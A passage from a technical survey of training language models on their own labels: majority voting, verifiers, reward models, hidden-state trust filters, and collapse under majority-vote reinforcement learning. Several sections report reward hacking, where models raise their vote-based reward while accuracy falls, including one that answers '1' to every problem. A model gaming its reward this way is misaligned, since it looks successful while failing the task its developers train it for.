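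*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder version of this effect. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, attempted each of 29,434 mathematics problems eight times. The paper classed a problem as uncertain if no more than six attempts gave the same answer, and a vote as usable if at least half did.

| Problems | No usable vote | Usable votes that were right |
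|---|---|---|
| All 29,434 | 9% | 87% |
| The 9,218 it was unsure of | 28% | 69% |

These figures imply that the vote was right on about 93% of the remaining 20,216 problems, where at least seven attempts agreed. A filter that required seven matching answers would keep 69% of the problems, with few wrong answers. But the model already gives those answers nearly every time, so training on them would change little, and the filter would remove the problems the model could learn from.

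Long problems are especially likely to be filtered out. Chen and colleagues show that if a solution has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, two attempts will agree at most 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A model may therefore be able to do every step but almost never produce enough matching answers to keep the problem.

The bias can build up over several rounds. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) describes how hard problems become rarer in the training data as a model repeatedly learns from its own successful solutions. Giving those problems more weight reduced the damage when the model had only one or two attempts at each.

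This problem doesn't seem to have affected multiplication. The filter probably favoured easier pairs of numbers, such as those with many zeros, but the same procedure solves every pair, so a model can learn from easy pairs what it needs for hard ones. Raising the difficulty gradually also helped, because there were always new problems that the models could mostly agree on. In subjects where hard problems need different knowledge or methods, training on easy ones may not help with the rest.

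Chen and colleagues tried to keep the hard problems by voting on easier ones instead. For each problem the model was unsure of, the model wrote up to three simpler related problems and attempted each eight times. They kept at most two of these simpler problems, and only those where at least six attempts gave the same answer. A copy of the model then scored the student's attempts at the original problem. This copy could see the worked solutions to the simpler problems, while the student saw only the original problem. The training therefore needed no label for the hard problem.

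This raised Qwen3-4B's average score on five mathematics tests from 41.0% to 54.2% when the model answered without a long reasoning phase. A rival method that took its vote on the hard problem reached 49.5%. When the model could reason at length, the difference was only half a point. The rival method's scores came from another team's training runs, which used different settings, and both teams reported the best saved version of the model for each test. Choosing that version requires correct answers, so a developer without any can expect smaller gains.

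## Checking answers with verifiers, reward models and trust scores

Voting only compares answers with one another, so it cannot catch a mistake that most of the models share. A verifier checks each answer on its own and can reject one that every model gave. Some verifiers need the correct answer, some apply an exact rule, and others learn from solved problems to recognize correct answers.

### Comparing with known answers

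STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) uses known answers to collect good reasoning. A language model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the method keeps it only if the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the correct one as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on all the reasoning the method kept, and the process repeats. ReST-EM (Singh et al., 2023) leaves out the hints. It samples many solutions to each problem and trains the model on those that reach the right answer.

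Both methods need the correct answer to every training problem. They produce new solutions but no new answers, so they can help with harder, unlabelled problems only through easy-to-hard generalization. Sun, Yu and colleagues measured this effect in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained Llemma, a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, on solutions to MATH problems of levels 1 to 3, then ran ReST-EM on the same levels. ReST-EM raised accuracy on easy test problems from 28.2% to 33.2%, but on levels 4 and 5 only from 12.2% to 12.6%, a difference of one problem out of about 260. With another set of starting solutions, the model solved one fewer hard problem after ReST-EM.

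### Exact checks without known answers

A program can check some answers without a reference answer, as it did for the integrals in LADDER. This also works for the mazes of Lee and colleagues, which have no loops, so only one route between two points avoids doubling back. A path is therefore the shortest if it follows passages at every move, ends at the goal, and visits no point twice.

The team tried checking the moves, the end point, or both. Checking the moves worked much better than checking only the end point. In the paper's sample maze, the correct path is 2 → 97 → 70 → 73 → 75 → 19. A model that leaves out 73 jumps from 70 to 75, though no passage connects them, and its path still ends at 19. The question also states the goal, so a model can easily end its path there without finding a route.

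Voting did about as well, so the program's main advantage here is that it needs one model instead of three. Voting also kept more than 99.7% of labels correct when the mazes grew by three points per round and the paths stayed at nine moves.

Proofs written in a formal language allow a stricter check, because a program can confirm every step. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) used such a program in a loop called expert iteration. A model attempts many statements, the program confirms the valid proofs, and the model trains on them before trying again. In one experiment, the statements were computer-generated inequalities, and combining more steps made them harder. The model proved six statements at difficulty level 6, for which it had no example proofs, while repeated attempts without retraining proved none.

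Six proofs are not many, but the statements and checks were the same, so the comparison shows what the training added. Training on easier proofs made the first successes possible, and even a perfect verifier is no help without any successes. The loop also needed no separate difficulty schedule, because training on statements the model could already prove prepared it for slightly harder ones.

If someone translates a problem into the formal language incorrectly, the proof checker will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated problem, even though that proof may not solve the original one.

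### Reward models trained on easier problems

Most subjects have no exact way to check an answer. Sun and colleagues instead trained reward models, which score solutions, on problems from levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark and used them on levels 4 and 5. They expected the ability to judge solutions to carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. Some of the reward models predicted whether the final answer was right, some scored each step, and some did both.

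The scores can be used in a weighted vote, where each solution counts in proportion to its score. Suppose five solutions give the answer 12, with an average score of 0.2, and three give 15, with an average score of 0.6. A plain vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.8 to 1.0.

Weighted votes beat plain ones, especially on hard problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on test problems of all levels. The best plain-vote score for a model of that size trained only on easy problems was 46.0%, but that vote used 256 solutions per problem, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts. A reward model trained on introductory exercises also helped in programming. When it picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems that a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%.

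In a loop, however, the scores have to improve the next model, not just choose among its answers. Sun and colleagues tested this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy for two sets of starting solutions, one from GPT-4 and one from ChatGPT.

| Training | GPT-4 set, easy | GPT-4 set, hard | ChatGPT set, easy | ChatGPT set, hard |
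|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems, known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, with reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. Adding the reward model and adding the hard problems each led to only two more hard problems solved, which could be chance. With another algorithm, iterative DPO, adding the hard problems reduced accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%. The team also used validation problems from all five levels to choose when to stop training, so the runs did use some answers to hard problems. The evidence that a reward model trained on easy problems can choose among answers to hard problems is much stronger than the evidence that it can teach a model to solve them.

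One reason is that hard problems are more difficult to filter even if the verifier is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model's accuracy is *p*, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, then

(right answers kept) / (wrong answers kept) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / *b*

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, purity (the share of accepted answers that are right) is 91%. If the model is right 20% of the time, purity falls to 71%, and at 5% it falls to 34%. To keep purity at 90% in that last case, the verifier would have to accept right answers about 170 times as often as wrong ones.

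In practice, verifiers may also get worse at telling the two apart. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter on MATH and applied it to Omni-MATH, a harder collection with difficulty ratings. The table shows what the filter kept from two teachers, with percentages calculated from the results of the paper's two automatic graders.

| Difficulty rating | Problems | Kept, 1.7-billion teacher | Of these, right | Kept, 8-billion teacher | Of these, right |
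|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% | 261 | 85% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% | 146 | 73% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% | 44 | 70% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% | 57 | 42% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% | 53 | 45% |

For the smaller teacher, the filter kept 51 labels on the 1,847 problems rated 4 or higher, and only 10 of those labels were right. The overall purity of 69% comes almost entirely from easy problems. These figures don't separate the effect of the teacher's lower accuracy on hard problems from that of any loss of skill in the filter. Either way, a student would get very little reliable supervision on the hardest problems.

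### Reading the teacher's internal state

Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter the teacher's answers with a trust function, a small network trained on problems with known solutions. It takes the teacher's hidden state (the numbers inside the model from which it computes its next piece of text) at the end of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The teacher already produces these numbers while answering, so scoring adds very little computation.

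The team tested several filter designs on chess puzzles and measured them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Reading the hidden state at the end of the answer gave 0.96. Reading it at the end of the question, before the teacher had written a move, gave 0.74, so even without a move to judge, the filter can partly predict which puzzles the teacher is likely to solve.

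The filter needs a fair number of labelled examples. Its AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. AUC fell steeply when the format changed, to 0.56 when a filter trained on chess judged general-knowledge answers.

In mathematics, the trust function, which takes little compute, did about as well as a specialised reward model with 72 billion parameters. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 22.0% on AIME with the trust function's selection and 23.3% with the reward model's. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 27.9% with the trust function's selection and 27.5% with the reward model's.

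The 4-billion-parameter student started at 10.9% and reached 19.6% with a random selection of the teacher's labels, so most of its gain did not depend on the filter. Both models came from the Qwen family, which earlier research had found could improve at mathematics even from meaningless rewards. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a small Gemma teacher. They trained the filter on GSM8K and used it to select 500 MATH problems. Randomly selected labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while filtered labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels. This is better evidence for the filter, but the teacher could probably solve most of these problems, since it scored 43.5% on the test itself.

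### A filtered chain in chess

The first chess chain had no filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chess chain that uses trust functions as a filter. It starts with Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) and moves through larger models of the same family to Qwen3-14B. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles. The table shows the share of test puzzles solved.

| Source of labels | 4-billion student | 8-billion student | 14-billion student |
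|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the 0.6-billion model, unfiltered | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| One step from the 0.6-billion model, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| One step from the 8-billion model, filtered | – | – | 46.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Ground truth | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

For the largest student, the filter alone added 6.0 points and the chain alone added 1.0. Together they added 10.1, so the chain helped more when the labels were cleaner. Using the 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher, without a chain, gave about half of the filtered chain's advantage over a single filtered step.

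Part of every gain came from learning the format. The untrained models scored 0% because they often failed to write a valid move. After brief training on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles, the first teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. The largest student trained on its unfiltered labels, most of which were presumably wrong, solved 38.1%, so it must have already known a good deal of chess. Comparing the trained versions with each other therefore measures the filter's effect better than comparing them with the untrained models.

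The filter uses the internal state of one particular model, so it cannot simply be reused with the next teacher. The paper does not state whether each link had a new filter, but it mentions training "neural trust functions and successive students over multiple iterations", which suggests that each link did. The same labelled puzzles could probably be reused at every link, since each new teacher would only have to answer them.

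Even so, the chain depends on a lot of ground truth. The filter version that worked best in the design tests used 50,000 labelled puzzles, as many as the ground-truth student trained on. Someone with that many labels could train the student on them directly, though in this experiment using them to build a filter would have been the better choice.

### How filtered labels can beat correct ones

Labels with mistakes could beat ground truth because the two students trained on different puzzles. The ground-truth student trained on a random selection, while the filter chose the other student's puzzles from a large pool.

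To separate the effect of puzzle selection from that of the labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles the filter had selected but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, which changed 4.7% of the labels. The 14-billion-parameter student then scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% using the teacher's moves and about 40% using randomly chosen puzzles and official moves. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from the choice of puzzles.

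The remaining half point may come from flaws in the official labels. Each puzzle has only one accepted move, but a position can have more than one good move, such as two different checkmates. When the filter kept a move that the dataset marked as wrong, Stockfish, a strong chess engine, often rated that move higher than the official answer.

It is less clear why the selected puzzles were better for training. They were easier than average, but training the largest student on a random set of equally easy puzzles, with the teacher's unfiltered labels, gave 35.9%, less than the 38.1% from puzzles of all difficulties. Switching to easier puzzles had helped the students with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Difficulty could still explain the result for the largest student, because many of the easier puzzles had wrong labels. Equally easy puzzles with correct labels would be a fairer test.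 The team also found that the selected examples pushed the student's internal values in more similar directions during training, which might make learning more stable.

Training on filtered labels did not always work nearly as well as training on correct ones. With OLMo2 models, also on chess, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones, even though the filter's purity was 93% and the teacher was much more accurate than Qwen3-0.6B. This may be because the student could learn too little from the puzzles that the small teacher could solve.

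### Setting a threshold for trust

These experiments kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring labels. A developer who doesn't know how many are safe to keep could choose a minimum trust score, using a calibration set, a small group of problems with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the true share of wrong labels above a given score:

upper limit = observed share of wrong labels + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

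Here *n* is the number of calibration examples above the threshold, and *δ* is the accepted risk that the true share exceeds the upper limit. The developer picks the lowest threshold that keeps the upper limit within a chosen maximum.

Suppose 3% of the labels above the threshold are wrong, the maximum is 10%, and the developer wants 95% confidence, so *δ* = 0.05. The square root can be at most 0.07, which gives

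*n* ≥ ln(20) / (2 × 0.07²) ≈ 306

All 306 examples have to score above the threshold. In the team's chess test, about 16% of the puzzles did, so a developer would need roughly 1,900 labelled puzzles to get 306.

The formula also assumes that the developer fixed the threshold in advance. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by luck. The simplest correction divides *δ* by the number of thresholds tried. The table shows how many examples above the threshold this correction requires for a 10% maximum and 95% confidence.

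| Observed share wrong | One threshold | 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 381 |
| 3% | 306 | 776 |
| 5% | 600 | 1,521 |
| 8% | 3,745 | 9,502 |

In the chess test, the team had 3,000 calibration puzzles and tried 3,000 thresholds, accepting a 10% risk. No threshold met the 10% maximum with the correction, so the team chose one without applying the correction. The share of wrong labels on separate puzzles stayed below 10%, but the formula did not guarantee this. Trying fewer thresholds would help, as would choosing the threshold on one half of the calibration set and testing it on the other.

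The calibration problems also have to resemble the ones the filter will be used on. Calibrating on easy problems does not guarantee the purity of labels for hard ones, so a developer who raises the difficulty in steps would need some correct answers at each new level.

### The gap between generating and verifying

A model that has to check its own answers can improve only if it is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as the generation-verification gap:

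gap = accuracy of the answers after filtering − accuracy before filtering

The comparison uses the same questions before and after filtering. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, then 57% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between the accepted answers and all the model's answers is 17 points. Training on the accepted answers should improve the model by about that much, minus whatever it fails to learn from them. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero.

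Song and colleagues had base models from several families, all released in 2024 or earlier, judge their own answers. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of factual questions from Natural Questions correctly, but filtering its answers by its own judgments raised accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for recognising a correct answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) examines the gap between generating and verifying factual answers in more detail.

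This can be reconciled with the 98% purity that trust functions reached on general-knowledge questions. A trust function can drop the questions that the teacher answers badly, whereas Song and colleagues compared different answers to the same question. The trust function also learned from a large set of questions with correct answers, which gave it information that a model judging itself lacks.

A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a model to check. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and filtering raised this to 26%. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 2% and gained nothing from filtering, probably because it could not apply the rules reliably even when checking answers.

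When Song and colleagues used one model to check another, stronger verifiers helped more. But a given verifier helped less as the model it was checking became stronger, because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. In a chain where weaker models supervise stronger ones, a verifier that works at the first link may therefore add little at later ones unless it improves too.

Combining checks can help somewhat. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its own answers by three methods, which included estimating the probability that an answer was correct and scoring it out of ten with reasons. It gained 2.5 points on mathematics problems with the best single method and 3.7 points when it kept only answers that passed all three. The methods' results overlapped less than one might expect, although the models most often gave their own answers full marks.

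Repeated rounds of training shrink the gap. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right went down. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognise rare correct answers, so training made those answers even rarer. The questions stayed the same throughout. Harder ones might have given the models more to learn, but only if the models could still recognise their own correct answers.

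## Majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning

The schemes described so far label a set of problems, filter the answers and then train. Reinforcement learning can combine these stages into one short step and repeat it hundreds of times, using the majority vote as the reward instead of using it to choose which problems to keep.

### How one update works

At each step, the current model answers a small batch of problems several times each. The most common final answer to a problem counts as correct, and every sample gets

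reward = 1 if its answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

As in GRPO, training then favours samples that score above their problem's average. The updated model votes on the next batch, so the labels can change at every step. The basic method keeps every problem, even if the winning answer got only a few votes.

Suppose five of eight samples answer 12 and three answer 15. The average majority-vote reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The table shows how far each sample's reward is above or below the average, and compares the majority-vote reward with rewards based on the correct answer.

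| Reward | Samples answering 12 | Samples answering 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Correct answer, if it is 12 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Correct answer, if it is 15 | −0.375 | +0.625 |

If 12 is right, the vote gives the same update as the correct answer would, but if 15 is right, it gives the opposite update.

### Early gains on small test sets

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a model on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. They call this test-time reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 answers to each question for the vote and used 32 of them to update the model. They trained separately on each test, with 80 passes through the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and 10 passes through the 500 questions of MATH-500. The table gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training.

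| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions from one test also improved its performance on the others.

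How well the method works depends on what the model can already do. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), 30 steps of the same training raised a Qwen model from 54.2% to 70.5% on MATH-500, but only from 2.2% to 5.2% on a set of logic puzzles.

### Collapse on a larger collection

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on ordinary training sets and tested the model on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 answers per problem.

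On MATH and the AIME problems, rewarding the majority answer worked about as well as rewarding the correct answer, and accuracy on the held-out tests roughly doubled at its peak. Some of this improvement was probably easy to get, because in the paper's examples the untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer.

On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached with correct answers, and then fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model wrote a few incoherent words and the answer 1 for every problem. This earns the maximum reward because every sample matches the majority answer. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse, as did training a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

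At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps. The decline began before the model had seen most of the problems, so repeating problems too often cannot have caused it.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every held-out test, so 1% of DAPO with correct answers, about 174 problems, was enough to choose a good stopping point.
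- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted on every problem once, and training used those labels throughout. This was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- **Using easier problems.** The team kept the third of DAPO that the original model found easiest. Accuracy held up over three passes and came close to that of training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

The third remedy worked whether the team chose problems by the model's accuracy or by how often its samples agreed, which requires no labels. The team used one fixed set of easy problems, so the result doesn't show whether gradually raising the difficulty would also work. Training ran for three passes over a third of the data, which is only as many steps as one pass over all of it, and the team acknowledges that longer training could still end in collapse.

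### Why the most common answer wins

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a mathematical argument that the vote strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. If *p* is the probability of the most common answer, a complete update would change it to

new *p* = *p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

Here β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The formula multiplies the odds of the most common answer by the same factor at each update. If that factor is 2, the odds of 12 against 15 go from 5:3 to 10:3 and then to 20:3, so the probability of answering 12 rises from 62.5% to 77% and then 87%. After ten updates it is above 99.9%, so the model almost never answers 15, even if 15 is correct.

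The proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that its probability rises at every step. A real training step covers only part of the distance in the formula, and a probability could keep rising but level off below 1. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, rules this out in a simple case with two possible answers and three samples per vote. The average push on the log-odds of an answer with probability *p* is then proportional to

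*F*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

This is positive for every *p* between 50% and 100%, so the more common answer keeps gaining, though very slowly near 100% because the samples rarely disagree. Neither formula depends on which answer is true.

He et al. also trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 25 problems, one at a time. They rewarded confidence instead of agreement, which should have a similar effect. For 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in its first answer, whether right or wrong. For the other three, it changed whether the answer was correct.

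However, training on wrong answers can improve accuracy on other problems. The team chose 32 problems on which almost every initial vote was wrong, and trained on those votes. Within 100 steps every vote was wrong, but accuracy improved on two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The argument about single problems therefore doesn't explain improvement on problems outside the training set. It also doesn't explain how a model could end up answering 1 to everything, since 1 can't have been the most common answer to most of the problems.

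### The number of training problems

He and colleagues found that collapse also depends on how many problems the model trains on. They drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each set for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the votes became less accurate, a form of reward hacking. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems each held across three random seeds.

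They think a model trained on a small set memorises answers to those problems without otherwise changing much. In support of this, training on 512 problems changed the original model's output probabilities about twice as much as training on 32.

These runs also differed in how often they repeated each problem. Because every run had the same length, each problem came up 600 times in the set of 32, 150 times in the set of 128, about 38 times in the set of 512, and roughly once in the largest set. A model that sees the same 32 problems 600 times soon gives the same answer to each one every time. All its answers to a problem then earn the same reward, so the reward gives it nothing more to learn.

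The limit also varies between models. Shafayat et al. trained on 919 AIME problems for ten passes without a collapse. On the full DAPO set, He et al. found that a Llama base model failed within 40 steps and a Qwen base model within 200. A Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions was still receiving mostly correct rewards at the end of its run.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

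Two papers from October 2026 look at how problems affect one another during training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why training can work even when many votes are wrong. Each problem in a batch contributes a change to the same parameters, and the update is the sum of those changes. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own contribution.

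What matters is then whether the mistakes add up. If correct labels push the model in a partly shared direction and wrong ones push it in unrelated directions, the useful part of the sum grows with the number of problems, but the error grows only with its square root. If a wrong vote reverses a problem's update, as in the example with 12 and 15, their result becomes

relative error = 2 × √(*ε* / (1 + (*B* − 1) × *ρ*))

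The relative error is the size of the misdirected part of the update divided by the size of the correct update. *B* is the number of problems in the batch, *ε* is the share with a wrong vote, and *ρ* is the average similarity between the correct updates for two problems. With 30% of votes wrong and a similarity of 0.02, the relative error is 96% for 16 problems, 44% for 256 and 24% for 1,024. If the errors from wrong votes were as similar to one another as the correct updates are, the relative error would never fall below 60%, however large the batch.

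These values are realistic for the team's main model, Qwen3-4B-Base. In its first batch of 256 problems, 76 votes were wrong, and the similarity was about 0.02 where the vote was right. The measured relative error was 43% at the start and 24% after 20 steps. The close match at the start is partly luck, since many wrong votes don't exactly reverse the update. Even among the 76 problems with wrong votes, the combined update made the correct answer more likely for 82%, according to an estimate that assumes a very small step.

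The team also tested the idea by changing correct rewards on purpose, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the last column, 1 means the expected update points in the same direction as with correct rewards, and a negative number means it points away from that direction. Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

| Reward | Samples with the wrong reward | Direction of the update |
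|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, more reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Reward errors were very damaging when they followed a rule based on length, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The same number of random errors was harmless.

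This helps explain how a model can become better than its first votes. Wilson and colleagues point out that in the original test-time experiment, the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. In their own training run, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training that used none of these problems, it was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change.

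The evidence comes from a run of only 20 steps. By the end, correct rewards were already better, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voted rewards. The mistakes were also somewhat correlated from one step to the next, and they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

### How problems can pull one another towards one answer

Ding explains how a shared mistake could start very small and grow. In a simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −, and half the problems lean toward + and half toward −. The log-odds of + for each problem depend on one number specific to that problem and one shared by all the problems, such as a general preference for +.

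A small shared shift towards one answer grows if the model starts out giving its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time, and shrinks if it starts above that. Suppose the model starts at 60%, and a random shift towards + raises this to 65% on problems where it prefers + and lowers it to 55% on problems where it prefers −. By the formula for *F*, the push is then 0.068 towards + and 0.025 towards −, so the shift grows. If the model starts at 90% and the shift produces 92% and 88%, the pushes are 0.062 and 0.080, so the shift shrinks.

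Training is therefore a race. Each problem becomes more certain of its own answer, which eventually stops the shared preference from growing. But with more problems, each one comes up less often and takes longer to become certain, while the shared preference receives a push from every problem in every batch. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

critical number ≈ 2.6 / (*λ*² × ln(0.096 / *F*(*p*)))

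Here *λ* measures how strongly each problem depends on the shared number, and *p* is the initial probability of the preferred answer. The value 2.6 comes from simulations, and 0.096 is the largest value of *F*. The table shows the result for *λ* = 0.1.

| Initial probability of the preferred answer | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 190 |
| 62% | about 490 |
| 70% | about 1,900 |
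| 75% | about 10,000 |
| 80% | no collapse at any number |

A limit between 128 and 512 is well within this range, but this is weak evidence for the theory because nobody has measured *λ* for a language model. The qualitative prediction, that less confident models collapse with fewer problems, fits more of the results. It would explain why the easiest third of DAPO was stable despite having about 5,800 problems.

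Ding also trained a small transformer to determine whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version designed to have no shared preference never collapsed, and adding one back caused collapse, which is good evidence that a shared preference can cause collapse. Predicting collapse from the initial network worked much less well. The best method was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

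### What would decide between the explanations

The two October papers agree that the share of wrong votes matters less than whether their effects point the same way. Their results could both be true, because mistakes could be unrelated for the first 20 steps and become aligned later. Wilson and colleagues measured accumulation slightly faster than random, which might be an early sign of this alignment but could also level off.

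However, their practical advice is nearly opposite. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied problems and warn that mistakes may build up when problems are repeated. Ding suggests starting with problems on which the model is confident, or training on small groups of problems, because having many undecided problems causes the collapse. The stable runs on 32 and 128 problems involved far more repetition than the failed runs, which favours Ding's advice, at least for long training.

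Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, taken from the original model's votes, were almost as accurate as votes from the current model but gave much less of the correct update, whereas Shafayat and colleagues reached similar accuracy with both. Fixed labels may improve a model more slowly but keep working for longer. Comparing both kinds of label over the same long training run could test this.

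The most useful experiment would measure how similar the mistakes are to one another throughout a run that collapses. For two runs with the same number of steps, one on 128 problems and one on 512, Ding's theory predicts that the mistakes will start to align only in the run on 512, and before accuracy falls. If accuracy fell while the mistakes remained unrelated, neither paper would explain the collapse.

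Another experiment could use several thousand problems on which the model is confident but wrong. If the single-problem argument is the main explanation, this should be one of the worst training sets. Under Ding's theory, the model would become more certain of its various wrong answers without giving the same answer to every problem. Training on the easiest third of DAPO can't separate these predictions, because the votes on easy problems are both more confident and more accurate.

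### Noticing collapse without labels

The clearest sign is the same answer appearing for unrelated problems. A user can track the share of problems in each batch that have the same winning answer. In competition mathematics, where answers vary widely, this share should stay low. The check is much weaker for yes-or-no questions, and varied answers don't prove that training is going well. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced, the small network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance.

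A sudden jump in the reward is another warning sign. In the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, the reward and the distance between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model both jumped at about the time accuracy fell. In the run on easy problems, the reward quickly reached about 0.9 without any collapse, so a high reward alone is not a bad sign. The distance from the original model stayed much lower in that run, so it may be more informative.

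Reading a few responses can also reveal collapse, since the collapsed model wrote short, incoherent ones. In Wilson and colleagues' run, the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, while the accuracy of the votes stayed about the same. Randomness in the output is harder to interpret, because it fell faster with voted rewards than with correct ones in He and colleagues' experiments but rose sharply after step 15 in Wilson and colleagues'.

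He and colleagues propose the "model collapse step" as a measure of how long a model can train on its own votes, and say that it requires no correct answers. But they define it as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%, and calculating that accuracy requires correct answers. A user without correct answers would have to use one of the other signs instead.

Slow damage is the hardest to detect. In the 20-step run on voted rewards, the average reward exceeded true accuracy by 9 percentage points at first and by 15 at the end, and measuring that gap requires the correct answers. A user with labels for easy problems can at least keep testing the model on those. This test would immediately catch a model that gives one answer to everything, but it might miss one that is becoming more certain of wrong answers to hard problems.

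## How errors are corrected or multiplied from round to round

When a model learns from another model's labels, a wrong label can disappear in the next round, survive it, or lead to more wrong labels. An invented formula illustrates what decides the outcome:

next error = *k* × (1 − *f*) × current error + new error

The error is the share of labels that are wrong, and *f* is the share of those wrong labels that a filter removes. The amplification, *k*, is the number of mistakes the next model makes for each wrong label it is trained on. The new error comes from other causes, such as harder problems.

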